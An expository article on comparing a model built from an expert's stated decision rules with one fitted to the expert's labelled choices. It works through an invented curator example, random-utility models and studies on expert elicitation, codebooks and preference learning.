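# Comparing a model of an expert's stated rules with a model of the expert's choices

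## Stated rules, labelled choices and intent

An expert at a certain kind of decision, such as which loans to approve or which scans need a second look, can pass that skill to a machine in two ways. The expert can explain how to decide, and a developer can turn the explanation into a program. Or the expert can decide a few dozen or a few thousand cases, and a learning algorithm can search the decisions for a pattern. The two resulting models often differ, because experts may describe their decisions imperfectly or choose inconsistently. One family of methods builds both models from the same expert and studies the cases where their outputs differ.

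Builders of expert systems, the rule-based advisory programs of the 1970s and 1980s, mostly encoded what experts told them, which was slow and expensive. Michalski and Chilausky (1999), in a paper first published in 1980, developed rules for diagnosing soybean diseases both by direct encoding and by induction from examples, and reported an advantage for induction. Developers of content moderation systems now face the same choice. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), traditional safety classifiers have to infer the policy behind their labels from thousands of examples. The gpt-oss-safeguard models take the written policy as input along with the content, so a developer can revise the policy without retraining the model. OpenAI adds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better.

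### The terms, and a curator's reading list

In this invented example, a curator picks articles for a reading list and tells a developer how: "evidence counts double, novelty once, fame not at all". Each article has scores for the strength of its evidence (E), its novelty (N) and the fame of its author (F).

The curator's sentence is a *stated rationale*, an expert's own account of how the expert decides cases or how someone should decide them. It may consist of words, scores or rules. The curator's past picks are *labelled choices*, recorded decisions on particular cases, which may be labels, ratings or picks between two options. Economists draw a similar line between stated and revealed preferences. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies that distinction to language models and notes that statements tend to reflect ideals, intentions or socially desirable answers, whereas choices emerge under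 the pressure of context and trade-offs.

The developer uses the sentence to write a *rule-derived model*, which predicts decisions by applying the stated rationale. In this example, the model is the score 2E + N. An algorithm fits a *choice-derived model* to the past picks without using the stated rationale, and the resulting formula is 2E + N + 5F. Suppose two new articles then arrive.

| Article | E | N | F | Rule score, 2E + N | Choice score, 2E + N + 5F |
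|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 1 | 14 | 19 |

The rule-derived model ranks A first, 17 to 14, but the choice-derived model ranks B first, 19 to 17. This pair is a *disagreement case*, meaning that the two models predict different decisions. Such cases are easy to find in this example because the formulas differ only in the fame term. If one article leads another by D points on 2E + N, the models disagree whenever the trailing article's author is more famous by more than D/5. A leads by 3 points, so the models disagree if B's author is more famous by more than 0.6.

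The curator's *intent* is what the expert wants the learned model to do, and it is distinct from both formulas. Researchers dispute whether statements, choices or reconsidered verdicts show intent best. A *description–intent mismatch* is a difference between what the stated rationale prescribes and what the expert wants. If the curator, all things considered, wants B on the list, the sentence has a mismatch at this pair. If the curator wants A, the sentence is correct here and the past picks are misleading. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) makes a related distinction for programs that act to maximise a numerical reward. It treats the reward a designer writes down as a proxy from which the machine must infer the true reward.

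### Why one source is not enough

Suppose the developer has only the sentence. The program 2E + N reproduces it exactly and passes any test derived from it. The program doesn't use fame, so none of its outputs can show that fame matters to the curator.

Suppose instead that the developer has only the picks. The formula 2E + N + 5F fits them, and nothing in the record shows that the curator rejects fame as a criterion. Ten thousand more picks would only help the developer estimate the weight of 5 on fame more precisely. In both situations, the developer can't find a mismatch because there is no independent source to compare with the model. A second source doesn't have to be better than the first to be useful, as long as it can fail in a different way.

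A developer with both sources could merge them. Bıyık, Losey and Palan (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, did this for robots, using a person's demonstrations to form a first estimate of the reward and then comparison questions to narrow it down. Merging is sensible when the sources complement each other, but it goes wrong when they conflict because a learning method has misread one of them. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, point out that the usual Bayesian method takes each candidate reward and multiplies together the probabilities of each source's evidence under it. In a sharp conflict, every candidate makes at least one source's evidence very improbable, and rescaling the tiny products is likely to give a meaningless result. Crude averaging hides the conflict. The average of the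 curator's two formulas is 2E + N + 2.5F, which puts A ahead by half a point, and nobody would then think to ask the curator about fame.

### What a conflict can mean

Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. A method that learns from her words may confidently infer that she prefers toast, while one that learns from her behaviour may confidently infer that she prefers cake. If both do, at least one is wrong, but the conflict doesn't show which. Alice may have praised toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily and give in during moments of weakness.

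The conflict between the curator's stated rule and picks also has several possible explanations. The curator may have misstated the rule, or the developer may have translated it badly. The picks may be mistakes or noise. The curator may also have been answering different questions when stating the rule and making the picks.

A misstated rule is the clearest case of description–intent mismatch. The curator may want known names on the list, because readers open those articles, but have left this out of the rules through modesty or without ever noticing the preference. People do struggle to put their preferences into words. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent. An agent given a person's choices correctly predicted that person's picks in 13 new pairs 74% of the time, compared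 with 71% for an agent given the instructions. When a language model wrote the instructions from the same 13 choices, accuracy rose to 73%, which was not statistically different from the accuracy of the agent given the choices. The information could therefore be put into words, but the participants had trouble doing so. Ellis and Huang also note that a limited number of choices typically cannot determine a preference, while a statement can in principle be as precise as its writer likes.

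If an expert's stated rules are translated badly into a formula, the error is not the expert's. By "fame not at all" the curator may have meant that a famous name earns no points in itself, while still trusting a reported result more when it comes from an author with a good record. The formula 2E + N cannot represent this distinction. *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (2025) reports a test in which rules extracted from a radiologist matched the radiologist's own diagnoses in 18 of 30 cases. The other 12 needed features outside the 11 attributes available to the rules, so no rules over those attributes could have captured them.

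Language models can now apply a written rule directly, but they still have to interpret it. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a reasoning model ranked chatbot answers by applying the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave, and about 1,000 people ranked the same answers by their own preference. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. OpenAI cautioned that reasoning models follow rules imperfectly and that the document leaves room for interpretation. It sorted proposed changes to the document into changes of principle and clarifications, where the principle already fitted what participants wanted but the wording was loose. The people who wrote the rules were not the people who ranked the answers, so some of the gap may be ordinary disagreement between a company and the public, which cannot explain a gap between a single expert's rules and choices.

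Asking people for numbers instead of sentences removes one layer of interpretation. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, had people rank chatbot answers and rate criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 to 10. Scores built from those ratings predicted individual rankings of new answers a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The criteria were pooled across participants, who often disagreed, so the figure understates how well one person's criteria might predict that person's own rankings.

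Translation can also fail when fitting a model to the choices. If famous authors happen to write more clearly, and nobody has scored clarity, the fitting algorithm will attribute clarity's effect to fame. The 5F would then be an artefact of the available scores, and the curator's denial would be honest and correct.

A single mistaken choice can't be told apart from a single noisy one. A curator who is swayed by well-known names, and would be embarrassed to see the pattern, will make the same mistake next month. This produces *systematic divergence*, a difference between stated rationale and choices that recurs and follows a pattern in the cases. *Label noise* is variation that does not recur when the expert decides the same case again. For example, the expert might pick B on a tired Friday and A on Monday. A small set of picks can contain enough noise to make a model give fame too much weight.

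*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) reports real cases of these problems at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that passes surplus food from shops and caterers to charities. Staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations trained models by choosing which of two charities should get a donation, and most then wrote rules for scoring charities on the same factors. One volunteer had favoured larger charities in some comparisons and smaller ones in others, then decided while writing the rule that size should not count.

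Their study also shows that a person's choices and stated rules can both be accurate and still conflict, because choices tend to record what the person does, while rules record what the person thinks the policy should be. A staff member who allocated donations found that the paired comparisons made them think about daily operations such as travel time. Writing rules made them think more about equity, and the resulting model favoured charities in poorer areas. After seeing both models, they chose the one trained on the comparisons, judging that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. The director of a shelter and food pantry chose his written rules, although they predicted only 76% of his answers on 50 new comparisons and his trained model predicted 90%. He thought policy should come from principles and did not trust his own case-by-case answers. Accuracy could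 not settle the matter for him, because it was measured against those answers.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

Two models can agree because both capture the expert's intent or because both miss the same part of it. Suppose the curator would never list a retracted article, but has never come across one and did not think to mention it. Both formulas will then rank a retracted article with a high evidence score at the top. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise this problem for rewards learned from two sources, where the more a machine relies on the rewards agreeing, the less protection it has when both assign high reward to something undesirable.

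Agreement also depends on which cases are tested. If every author in the curator's pool were unknown, F would always be zero and the formulas would give identical scores, so a test on that pool could not show whether they agree about a celebrated author.

In the lottery experiment, the two agents of Ellis and Huang predicted different choices in 25% of cases. Each case had two options, so one agent was right and the other wrong whenever they differed. Together with the accuracy figures of 74% and 71%, this implies that only the agent with the choices was right in about 14% of all cases, and only the agent with the instructions in about 11%. When they disagreed, then, the agent with the choices was right only slightly more often. Both were right in about 60% of cases and both wrong in roughly 15%, so about one in five of their agreements was wrong. Some of those errors must come from people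 who would choose differently on another day, which no model could predict.

### The procedure

A full comparison runs through five steps.

1. Build. The developer writes the rule-derived model from the stated rationale and fits the choice-derived model to the labelled choices, keeping each source out of the other model. Some decided cases stay out of both. These are the *held-out cases*.
2. Compare. The developer runs both models on the held-out cases, measures how often and how far they differ, and collects the disagreement cases.
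3. Diagnose. The developer checks the translation of the rule, has the expert decide some cases a second time to estimate label noise, and looks for a feature that the disagreements share. For the curator, that feature would be fame.
4. Return to the expert. In *adjudication* the expert looks again at a disputed case and may change the rule, the choice, both or neither.
5. Revise. The developer changes whatever the verdict calls for and runs the comparison again, because a repair for one pair of articles can reverse the order of others.

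The expert's verdict may match neither model. Krasheninnikov and colleagues imagine an assistant booking a flight for Alice, who has asked for the shortest flight but has usually bought cheaper ones. The options are nine hours for $1, five hours for $2, two hours for $6 and one hour for $9. Her request suggests the one-hour flight and her history suggests the nine-hour one, but a person who cares about both time and money could well want one of the two in between. Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend that the assistant ask her before booking. The curator might likewise settle on 2E + N + F, with fame as a minor consideration. A would then win by 17 to 15. It also won under the original rule, although that rule was wrong to leave fame out.

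Few projects have carried out every step. OpenAI acknowledged that it would have to go back to people to learn whether they supported a proposed rule change, but it did not check its final proposals with the participants. Lee and colleagues came closer. They labelled each person's two models "Model X" and "Model Y" to hide which was which, went through every test case on which the models disagreed with each other or with the person's own answer, and then asked the person to choose a model. Ten of the 15 participants chose the model trained on their choices, and five chose their written rules. Participants had to choose one whole model, however, even if they thought the rules were right about poverty and the trained model was right about travel time.

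## Turning an expert's explanation into a model that predicts

A developer can use an expert's explanation to predict decisions only after turning it into a procedure that takes a case and returns a decision. The developer has to choose a form for the procedure and settle questions the expert left open, and each of these choices can change the predictions.

### Three forms for one rule

The simplest model is a scoring rule, which gives points for each feature and adds them up. The food-donation stakeholders in Pittsburgh wrote rules of this kind. The curator's "evidence counts double, novelty once, fame not at all" becomes 2E + N, where E is the evidence score and N is the novelty score. A score can rank two articles, but a reading list also needs a cut-off, and the curator's sentence doesn't contain one. Suppose the curator, when asked, chooses 15 points. An article that scores only 3 for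 evidence but 10 for novelty then gets onto the list with 16 points, because a scoring rule lets strength on one feature make up for weakness on another.

The curator may object that weak evidence should never get through. If-then rules can express this. Suppose further questions produce the following set:

- If E is 3 or less, leave the article out.
- If E is 4 or 5, list the article only if N is 8 or more.
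- If E is 6 or more, list the article, unless the list already has one reporting the same result.

| Article | E | N | 2E + N | Score with a cut-off of 15 | If-then rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 17 | List | List |
| B | 5 | 4 | 14 | Leave out | Leave out |
| C | 5 | 7 | 17 | List | Leave out |
| D | 3 | 10 | 16 | List | Leave out |

The two forms agree on A and B, the articles from the earlier example, and disagree on C and D. Articles A and C have the same score, so no cut-off could separate them. If-then rules, however, can conflict with each other. If the curator adds "always list a prize-winning paper", the developer has to ask what happens to a prize-winning paper with an evidence score of 3.

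The third form is a language model that reads the curator's sentence together with an article and returns a decision. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models apply moderation policies this way. The model assesses the strength of the evidence, so nobody has to score the articles first. But errors are harder to trace, because a model that leaves out an article the curator wanted may have misjudged the evidence or misapplied the weights. A developer can separate the two jobs by having the language model score E and N and an ordinary program calculate 2E + N.

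### What the translation loses

The effect of "counts double" depends on the scales of the features. Two programs can both be fair readings of the curator's sentence and still rank articles differently. Suppose the evidence scores (E) in one batch of articles run only from 5 to 7, while novelty (N) runs from 0 to 10. An article with E = 7 and N = 3 gets 17 points, and one with E = 5 and N = 9 gets 19. If the developer first rescales both features to run from 0 to 1, the totals become 2.3 and 0.9, and the order reverses.

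*A Case Study in Knowledge Discovery and Elicitation* (Nicholson, Boneh and colleagues, 2013; first presented in 2001) describes several losses of this kind. Education researchers had written rules for diagnosing how schoolchildren misunderstand decimals, using a test with six types of question. The rules classed results on each type as "high" or "low", with 4 or 5 right answers out of 5 counting as high. The team then built a Bayesian network, a model that calculates the probability of each misconception from a child's answers. Under the rules, a child with one wrong answer on every type still had six high results and was placed among those who seemed to understand decimals. One version of the network used exact numbers of right answers and assumed that careless slips were rare. Six slips were improbable under that assumption, so this version moved the child to a leftover category.

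The network also weighted all six types of question equally, although the experts' rules gave most weight to the first two. Where the experts had no expectation about how a group of children would answer, the modellers filled the gap with a 50% chance of a right answer, a number the experts had never proposed.

Depending on the settings, the network gave 78% to 90% of the children the same detailed diagnosis as the rules did. Both came largely from the same experts, although the network also used data on how common each misconception was. The choices made in turning the experts' explanation into a network therefore changed the diagnosis for at least one child in ten. The experts welcomed most of these changes, which often moved a borderline child from a leftover category to a specific one. They judged that 1% to 4% of the diagnoses had changed for the worse.

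Experts also leave out exceptions, often because they seem too obvious to mention. Asking about extreme hypothetical cases can bring them out. *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* gives the example of a research team deciding whether to apply for funding, using seven yes/no criteria. The expert rejects a project that meets every criterion except fit with the funding call. This answer shows that poor fit alone rules out a project, which the list of criteria did not show, so all 64 combinations with poor fit can be marked as rejections.

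The scope of a rule can be just as unclear. The curator may have meant the rule only for research articles, while the developer also runs the program on essays. An essay without data then gets an evidence score of 0 and never makes the list, though the curator might enjoy essays and judge them on other grounds.

When a rule gives no answer, the developer can record a blank or supply a default, and the choice affects the reported accuracy. In *Probabilistic Dynamic Logic of Phenomena and Cognition*, Vityaev, Kovalerchuk and colleagues (2011) mined diagnostic rules from 156 mammogram cases. The rules gave no diagnosis in 22 cases and were right in 86% of the rest. Counting the 22 blanks as failures lowers accuracy to 74%. For a comparison with an expert's choices, it is better to report blanks separately, because a default would add decisions that the expert's explanation did not imply.

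### A radiologist's rules and the features they lacked

The same line of research on mammograms includes a measured case of missing features. Kovalerchuk, Triantaphyllou and colleagues (1996), in *Interactive Learning of Monotone Boolean Functions*, interviewed a medical expert about calcifications, small calcium deposits in the breast that can be a sign of cancer. The researchers described each case by 11 yes/no features, which gives 2<sup>11</sup> = 2,048 possible combinations, far too many to ask about one by one.

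The interviewers needed only about 40 questions, and the interview took no more than an hour. The expert first agreed that adding a warning sign never makes a case less suspicious. If a combination of signs is suspicious, adding more signs leaves it suspicious, and if a combination is harmless, so is any combination with only some of its signs. The expert also grouped eight of the features under two headings, "amount and volume" and "shape and density", so the interviewers could work out each heading separately before asking how the two combined.

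Kovalerchuk, Ruiz and colleagues (1998) give some of the resulting rules in plain words in *Prototype internet consultation system for radiologists*. One rule recommends a biopsy if either the way the deposits follow the milk ducts or the associated findings suggest cancer. Otherwise, it recommends a biopsy if at least two of these three suggest cancer: the deposits' amount and volume, their shape and density, and the comparison with an earlier scan.

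The method assembled these rules from the radiologist James Ruiz's answers to questions about described cases. Because he didn't have to state the rules himself, this avoided some of the trouble people have in putting a rule into words, but he could answer only in terms of the 11 features. That limit is the reported reason the rules matched only 18 of his 30 diagnoses in the test mentioned earlier. *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* gives this count in a review of earlier publications, including *Consistent and complete data and "expert" mining in medicine* (Kovalerchuck, Vitaev and Ruiz, 2001).

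If that account of the 12 mismatches is right, asking more questions about the same features would not have helped. But the evidence is weak because it comes from one radiologist, who was also a co-author, and only 30 cases. With so few cases, the true match rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 75%. A missing feature is also an easy explanation to give after a mismatch. Stronger evidence would be a pair of cases that have identical values on all 11 features but that the radiologist consistently diagnoses differently, since no rule using only those features could match both diagnoses. The researchers could also add the missing features and test the new rules on new cases.

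Ruiz's comments on the data-mined rules point to a similar gap. One rule classed a case as malignant if it had more than 30 calcifications, a volume above 5 cubic centimetres and moderate density. The rule was right on every test case it covered, but Vityaev and colleagues report that Ruiz thought it both promising and risky. His own comparable rule also required an irregular shape.

### Checking the translation with the expert

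Before blaming the explanation, the developer needs to know whether the program applies it as the expert meant. The developer can find out by asking the expert two questions about the same case. For article C, the developer would first ask the curator, "Under your rule, does this go on the list?" and then, "Do you want it on the list?" If the program's output differs from the first answer, the translation is wrong. If they agree but the curator wants something else, either the rule or the curator's pick is wrong, and the case is ready for adjudication.

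This check works best on cases where two plausible translations disagree, such as C and D. Asking about A and B would waste the curator's time, because both programs treat them alike.

Nicholson and colleagues ran such checks throughout their project. The education experts entered the answers of an imaginary child with a known misconception and looked at the probabilities the network produced. They also reviewed the records of real children whom the network and the original rules classified differently. The team repeated the checks after every change to the network until the experts were satisfied with its behaviour.

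That is a sensible way to build a tutoring system, but it can spoil a comparison between an expert's rules and choices. When experts adjust a program until its outputs look right, they put their judgement of individual cases into it. The rule-derived model then starts to resemble the choice-derived model, and the mismatch the developer was looking for disappears. It is safer to correct the translation on invented cases and stop changing it before using the held-out cases.

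### When a language model fills the gaps

A language model seems to avoid much of this work, since it accepts vague terms and almost always returns an answer. This is a drawback when testing the curator's rule. The scoring program leaves out an essay without data because its evidence score is 0, and the developer can see why. A language model may instead judge the essay on other grounds, using what it learned in training about which articles are worth reading. In that case, agreement with the curator may only reflect a shared opinion, and disagreement isn't evidence against the curator's sentence, since the sentence had no part in the decision.

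The funding example shows how plausible such gap-filling can be. The researchers asked the chatbot Perplexity AI what questions the team should consider, and its questions were broadly comparable to an expert's. The chatbot also proposed three ways of combining the answers into a decision. According to *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination*, these methods were reasonable in general, but the team didn't use them to decide.

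A model can also replace a clear rule with the everyday meaning of a word. Political scientists who label texts work from codebooks, which define each category and explain how to apply it. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) argue that earlier work with language models relied on a "universal label assumption", that a category's name is enough to classify a text correctly. But a codebook may define "protest" to exclude strikes, and a model that uses the everyday meaning will include them. To test whether models follow such definitions, Halterman and Keith collected three real codebooks, on protest events, political violence and party manifestos, along with texts that people had already labelled.

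Later work suggests that models use the written definitions, but unreliably. He, Murugesan and colleagues (2026) found that clearer codebooks substantially improved classification, especially for finely divided event types. But models that gave valid labels and could reproduce the definitions still failed tests in which the researchers made controlled changes to the codebook, so a model's ability to repeat a rule is poor evidence that the rule determined its answer.

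High accuracy also doesn't show that a model reproduces any particular expert's rule. Törnberg (2024), in *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, found that models working from written instructions did better than expert coders at labelling political messages on social media, which they could only do by departing from some of the experts' decisions.

A developer can test whether the curator's sentence controls the model's predictions by running the model with and without it. Only the predictions that differ can be credited to the sentence, and there may be very few of these if the rule matches ordinary opinion. The developer can then change the rule. If "fame not at all" becomes "fame counts five times", article B should now outscore A by 19 to 17, and a model that still picks A is not applying the weights. The developer should also let the model answer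 "the rule does not decide this" and count those answers as blanks.

### Nine experts and their written criteria

In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts' descriptions of their own criteria help a model predict their scores. Nine experts, three from language-technology research and six from the IT industry, scored business proposals that AI systems had generated from patents. The scores covered six dimensions: technical validity, innovativeness, specificity, need validity, market size and competitive advantage. The test set contained 438 proposals. Afterwards, the experts filled in a questionnaire about their background and how they scored each dimension, and explained their scores for a few example proposals.

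The model was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024. Lin and colleagues adapted it to each expert with AlphaEdit, a technique designed to change selected parts of a model while leaving the rest of its knowledge intact. One version used only the expert's background, a second added the stated criteria, and a third also added the explanations of examples. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the expert's score exactly.

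| Expert | Accuracy with background only (%) | Accuracy with criteria added (%) | Accuracy with criteria and explanations added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8 | 35.8 | 35.4 |
| D | 20.3 | 20.3 | 15.6 |
| F | 28.2 | 27.4 | 25.0 |
| C | 23.3 | 20.9 | 23.3 |
| B | 31.9 | 29.0 | 26.1 |
| H | 34.4 | 31.1 | 26.7 |
| E | 22.8 | 19.3 | 19.3 |
| I | 38.6 | 34.3 | 25.7 |
| G | 31.7 | 18.3 | 21.7 |

Adding the criteria lowered accuracy for seven experts, left it unchanged for expert D and raised it for expert A. The changes ranged from a gain of 2.03 points to a loss of 13.34, and averaged a loss of about 3. Lin and colleagues suggest that the experts relied on tacit knowledge, or know-how they could not put into words. They also suggest that the written criteria may be later rationalisations, because the experts answered the questionnaire after scoring.

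Both explanations are plausible, but most of the losses are small enough to be chance. Expert C's percentages, for example, would fit a fall from 10 correct scores out of 43 to 9. Lin and colleagues report no significance tests, and the effect of their editing was unstable. When they edited the model with a single scored example, the average gain varied from 2.54 to 7.97 points depending on which example they used. That spread is wider than the effect of adding criteria for any expert except G, whose figures would fit a fall from 19 correct scores out of 60 to 11. Still, seven losses against one gain is lopsided and gives no sign that the criteria helped.

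The editing method may be responsible for some of the loss. Researchers developed model editing mainly to change facts, such as who holds an office, and a scoring standard is not a fact of that kind. For expert D, ordinary fine-tuning on scored examples reached 45.92%, compared with 20.31% for editing with background information, so the model could evidently learn a good deal about D that editing did not teach it. In the prompting tests, the model received the task's general definitions of the dimensions, sometimes with scored examples, but not the expert's own criteria. The experiment therefore did not test the most direct use of a written rule, giving it to a capable model as an instruction. All the edited versions also used a few of the expert's scored examples, so none was derived from the rules alone.

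The model's size also matters. Before any adaptation, it matched the experts' scores 17.9% of the time and missed by two or more points 54.3% of the time. A model that performs this badly may be unable to use good criteria. Even after editing, its average accuracy was 9.86% on competitive advantage, 6.13% on need validity and 4.10% on innovativeness. Random guessing on a scale of ten points or fewer would be right at least 10% of the time. A model does worse than that only if it keeps giving scores that the experts rarely gave, which looks more like a poorly calibrated scale than missing expertise.

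Lin and colleagues instead attribute the low figures to dimensions that need outside knowledge or value judgements. Market size fits this explanation poorly, because they say it often depends on outside knowledge, yet the model averaged 34.47% on it.

The late questionnaire complicates any interpretation of the results. When the experts scored some proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. An honest description written after the first round could therefore fit the expert's later standards better than it fits the scores the model had to predict. Exact matching makes this worse because it counts a one-point shift as a complete miss.

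A better test would collect the criteria before the scoring and give them as instructions to a stronger model. It would also give each expert's model a colleague's criteria as a control. If the colleague's criteria lowered accuracy just as much, the cause of the drop would be the way the text was fed into the model, not the experts' descriptions of their own standards.

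## Inferring a model from an expert's choices

To get a formula from a record of past picks, a developer assumes a general form for how the expert chooses, then runs an algorithm to find the numbers in it that best fit the picks. For the curator's 2E + N + 5F, the developer assumed a weighted sum of evidence, novelty and fame, and the algorithm found the weights.

### From picks to probabilities

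For picks between two options, the standard form is the *linear random-utility model*. Each option has a utility, which is a weighted sum of its features plus random noise, and the expert picks the option with the higher total. The noise term represents label noise. For an article,

utility = w<sub>E</sub>E + w<sub>N</sub>N + w<sub>F</sub>F + noise

Because of the noise, the model predicts a probability for each pick. The probability of choosing A over B depends only on d, A's lead over B before the noise. Two versions are common:

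- Thurstone–Mosteller: P(A over B) = Φ(βd), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
- Bradley–Terry: P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−βd</sup>), the logistic curve.

In both the Thurstone–Mosteller and Bradley–Terry formulas, β measures how steady the expert is, with a larger β meaning less noise. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) traces the two formulas to different assumptions about the noise on each option. Normal, bell-shaped noise leads to Thurstone–Mosteller, and Gumbel noise, which is skewed to one side, leads to Bradley–Terry.

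The fitted formula scores article B 2 points higher than article A. With β set to 1, the Bradley–Terry probability that the curator picks B is 1/(1 + e<sup>−2</sup>), or 88%. Thurstone–Mosteller with noise of the same spread gives 86%, and the choice between the two versions rarely matters much.

The algorithm uses the same calculation to fit the weights. If the weight on fame were zero, as the curator's sentence implies, A would lead by 3 and the probability of picking B would be 5%. A record of the curator picking B is therefore evidence against a zero weight. The algorithm multiplies the probabilities of all the recorded picks and adjusts the weights to make the product as large as possible. For yes-or-no labels, it compares an article's utility with a fitted cut-off instead of another article's utility.

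The expert's choices determine only the ratios between the weights. Doubling every weight and halving β leaves all the predictions unchanged, so a fitted weight of 5 on fame can be interpreted only relative to the weights of 2 on evidence and 1 on novelty.

### Why a good fit does not reveal the reasoning

Suppose that F was always E/5 in the curator's past pool, so that fame rose in step with evidence. Each article would then get the same score from 2E + N + 5F as from 3E + N. No number of picks from that pool could show whether the curator rewards fame or ignores it and counts evidence triple. The formulas can rank two articles differently only if the pair breaks this pattern, as articles A and B do. The first formula scores B higher, and the second scores A higher, by 23 to 19.

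Features are rarely perfectly correlated, but weaker correlations also make the estimated weights less precise. In an ordinary regression on two features with a correlation of 0.9, the variance of each estimated weight is about five times what it would be if the features were uncorrelated, so the developer would need about five times as many decisions for the same precision.

A feature that is unrelated to the expert's judgements can even acquire a weight if it correlates with another feature that is related to them. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, modelled clinicians' ratings as weighted sums of the information they were given, and illustrated the problem with a textbook case. One cue has a correlation of 0.4 with the judgements, a second has a correlation of zero with them, and the two cues have a correlation of 0.707 with each other. Regression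 gives the first cue a weight of 0.8 and the second a weight of −0.566. These weights are calculated only from the correlations, so the second cue would get the same weight if the clinician had never seen it, even though the negative weight makes it look as if the clinician counts that cue against a patient.

Hoffman's remedy was to multiply each weight by the cue's own correlation with the judgements and divide the result by the share of variation that the whole formula explains. The phantom cue then gets a relative weight of 0, and the other cue gets 1. Hoffman also considered a judge who estimates pupils' intelligence from their school ratings and ignores their fathers' IQs. A regression that includes the ratings gives the fathers' IQs no weight, but if the developer never recorded the ratings, the fathers' IQs will serve as a proxy for them, as fame could for clear writing.

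Even without misleading correlations, models with very different weights can predict almost equally well. Around 1970, psychologists had found that a linear model of a judge often predicted outcomes better than the judge did. Robyn Dawes had suggested that the model captured the judge's policy without the effects of fatigue and distraction. To test this, he and his colleagues replaced the judge's weights with random ones, building 10,000 models for each prediction task. They fixed the sign of each feature's weight and drew its size at random. These models predicted almost as well as the models of the judges, and in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), Dawes wrote that his earlier explanation was wrong.

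Dawes and Bernard Corrigan published the full comparison in 1974, and Dawes tabulated it again in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). The figures are average correlations with the true outcome.

| Task | Judges | Linear models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
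| Graduate grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Graduate grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The random models did about as well as the models of the judges, and equal weights did better than both on every task. These results are for predicting outcomes, such as a student's grades, rather than reproducing the judge's decisions, but the reason for them applies to both. Dawes describes the problem as having a "flat maximum", meaning that weights some way from the best ones give nearly the same output. For example, the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y reverse the importance of two features, yet they correlate at 0.80 if the features are uncorrelated and at 0.93 if the features correlate at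 0.5.

A developer with few held-out cases will struggle to tell the correct weights from wrong ones. Suppose an expert chooses by X + 2Y, where X and Y are normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.5, and the choices are noisy enough that this formula predicts 80% of them. The reversed formula, 2X + Y, would predict about 77%. On 200 new pairs, the two formulas would disagree about 24 times, and the correct one would be right in about 15 of those. A fitted model is therefore better evidence that a feature matters, and in which direction, than of how much it matters, although the phantom cue shows that even the direction can be misleading.

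A model can also predict an expert's choices well even if its form is wrong. Hoffman called such models *paramorphic*, meaning, as Dawes explains, that a weighted average can simulate judges' judgements even if they don't compute one, consciously or otherwise. For example, a curator who follows the if-then rules from the previous section checks scores against thresholds without adding them. But the score 2E + N with a cut-off of 15 gives the same decision as the rules on 111 of the 121 possible combinations of whole-number scores from 0 to 10, ignoring the exception for duplicate results.

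Dawes argued that weighted sums approximate other processes well whenever increasing a feature always pushes the judgement in the same direction, whatever the values of the other features. Errors in the feature scores also improve the approximation, because they blur sharp thresholds into gradual slopes. Both conditions are common in expert judgement, so a weighted sum that predicts an expert's choices well is weak evidence that the expert weighs the features and adds them up.

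### Learning a rule for each feature

In a comparison, the ten combinations on which the score and the if-then rules differ would count as disagreement cases even if the curator had stated the rules correctly and always followed them. The error would lie in the assumption that each extra point of evidence is worth the same.

Cousins and colleagues relax that assumption. Their models first process each feature by a rule learned from the expert's choices, then combine the results in a fixed way. The learned rule for a feature, which they call an editing rule, converts its raw value into a contribution. It can ignore the feature, apply a threshold or give smaller and smaller rewards for further increases. The model then adds the contributions and compares the totals:

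P(A over B) = σ( Σ<sub>i</sub> [h<sub>i</sub>(A<sub>i</sub>) − h<sub>i</sub>(B<sub>i</sub>)] )

Here h<sub>i</sub> is the editing rule for feature i, and σ is an S-shaped curve such as the logistic. If every h<sub>i</sub> is a straight line, the formula reduces to the ordinary linear model. In a more flexible version, the value of one feature determines which editing rules apply to the others.

Cousins and colleagues derive this form from assumptions about how people compare options. One is that the order of presentation makes no difference. Another is that the effect of changing two features follows from the effects of changing each alone. The flexible version requires this second assumption only for features outside the chosen context. An expert who violates these assumptions may still be reasonable, but the model will misdescribe that expert.

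They tested the approach on 55 people who had repeatedly chosen which of two patients should receive a kidney, using a separate model for each person. The new models averaged 90% accuracy in both of the studies that supplied the data, compared with 90% and 89% for ordinary logistic models. Accuracy in predicting real people's choices therefore gave almost no reason to prefer either form.

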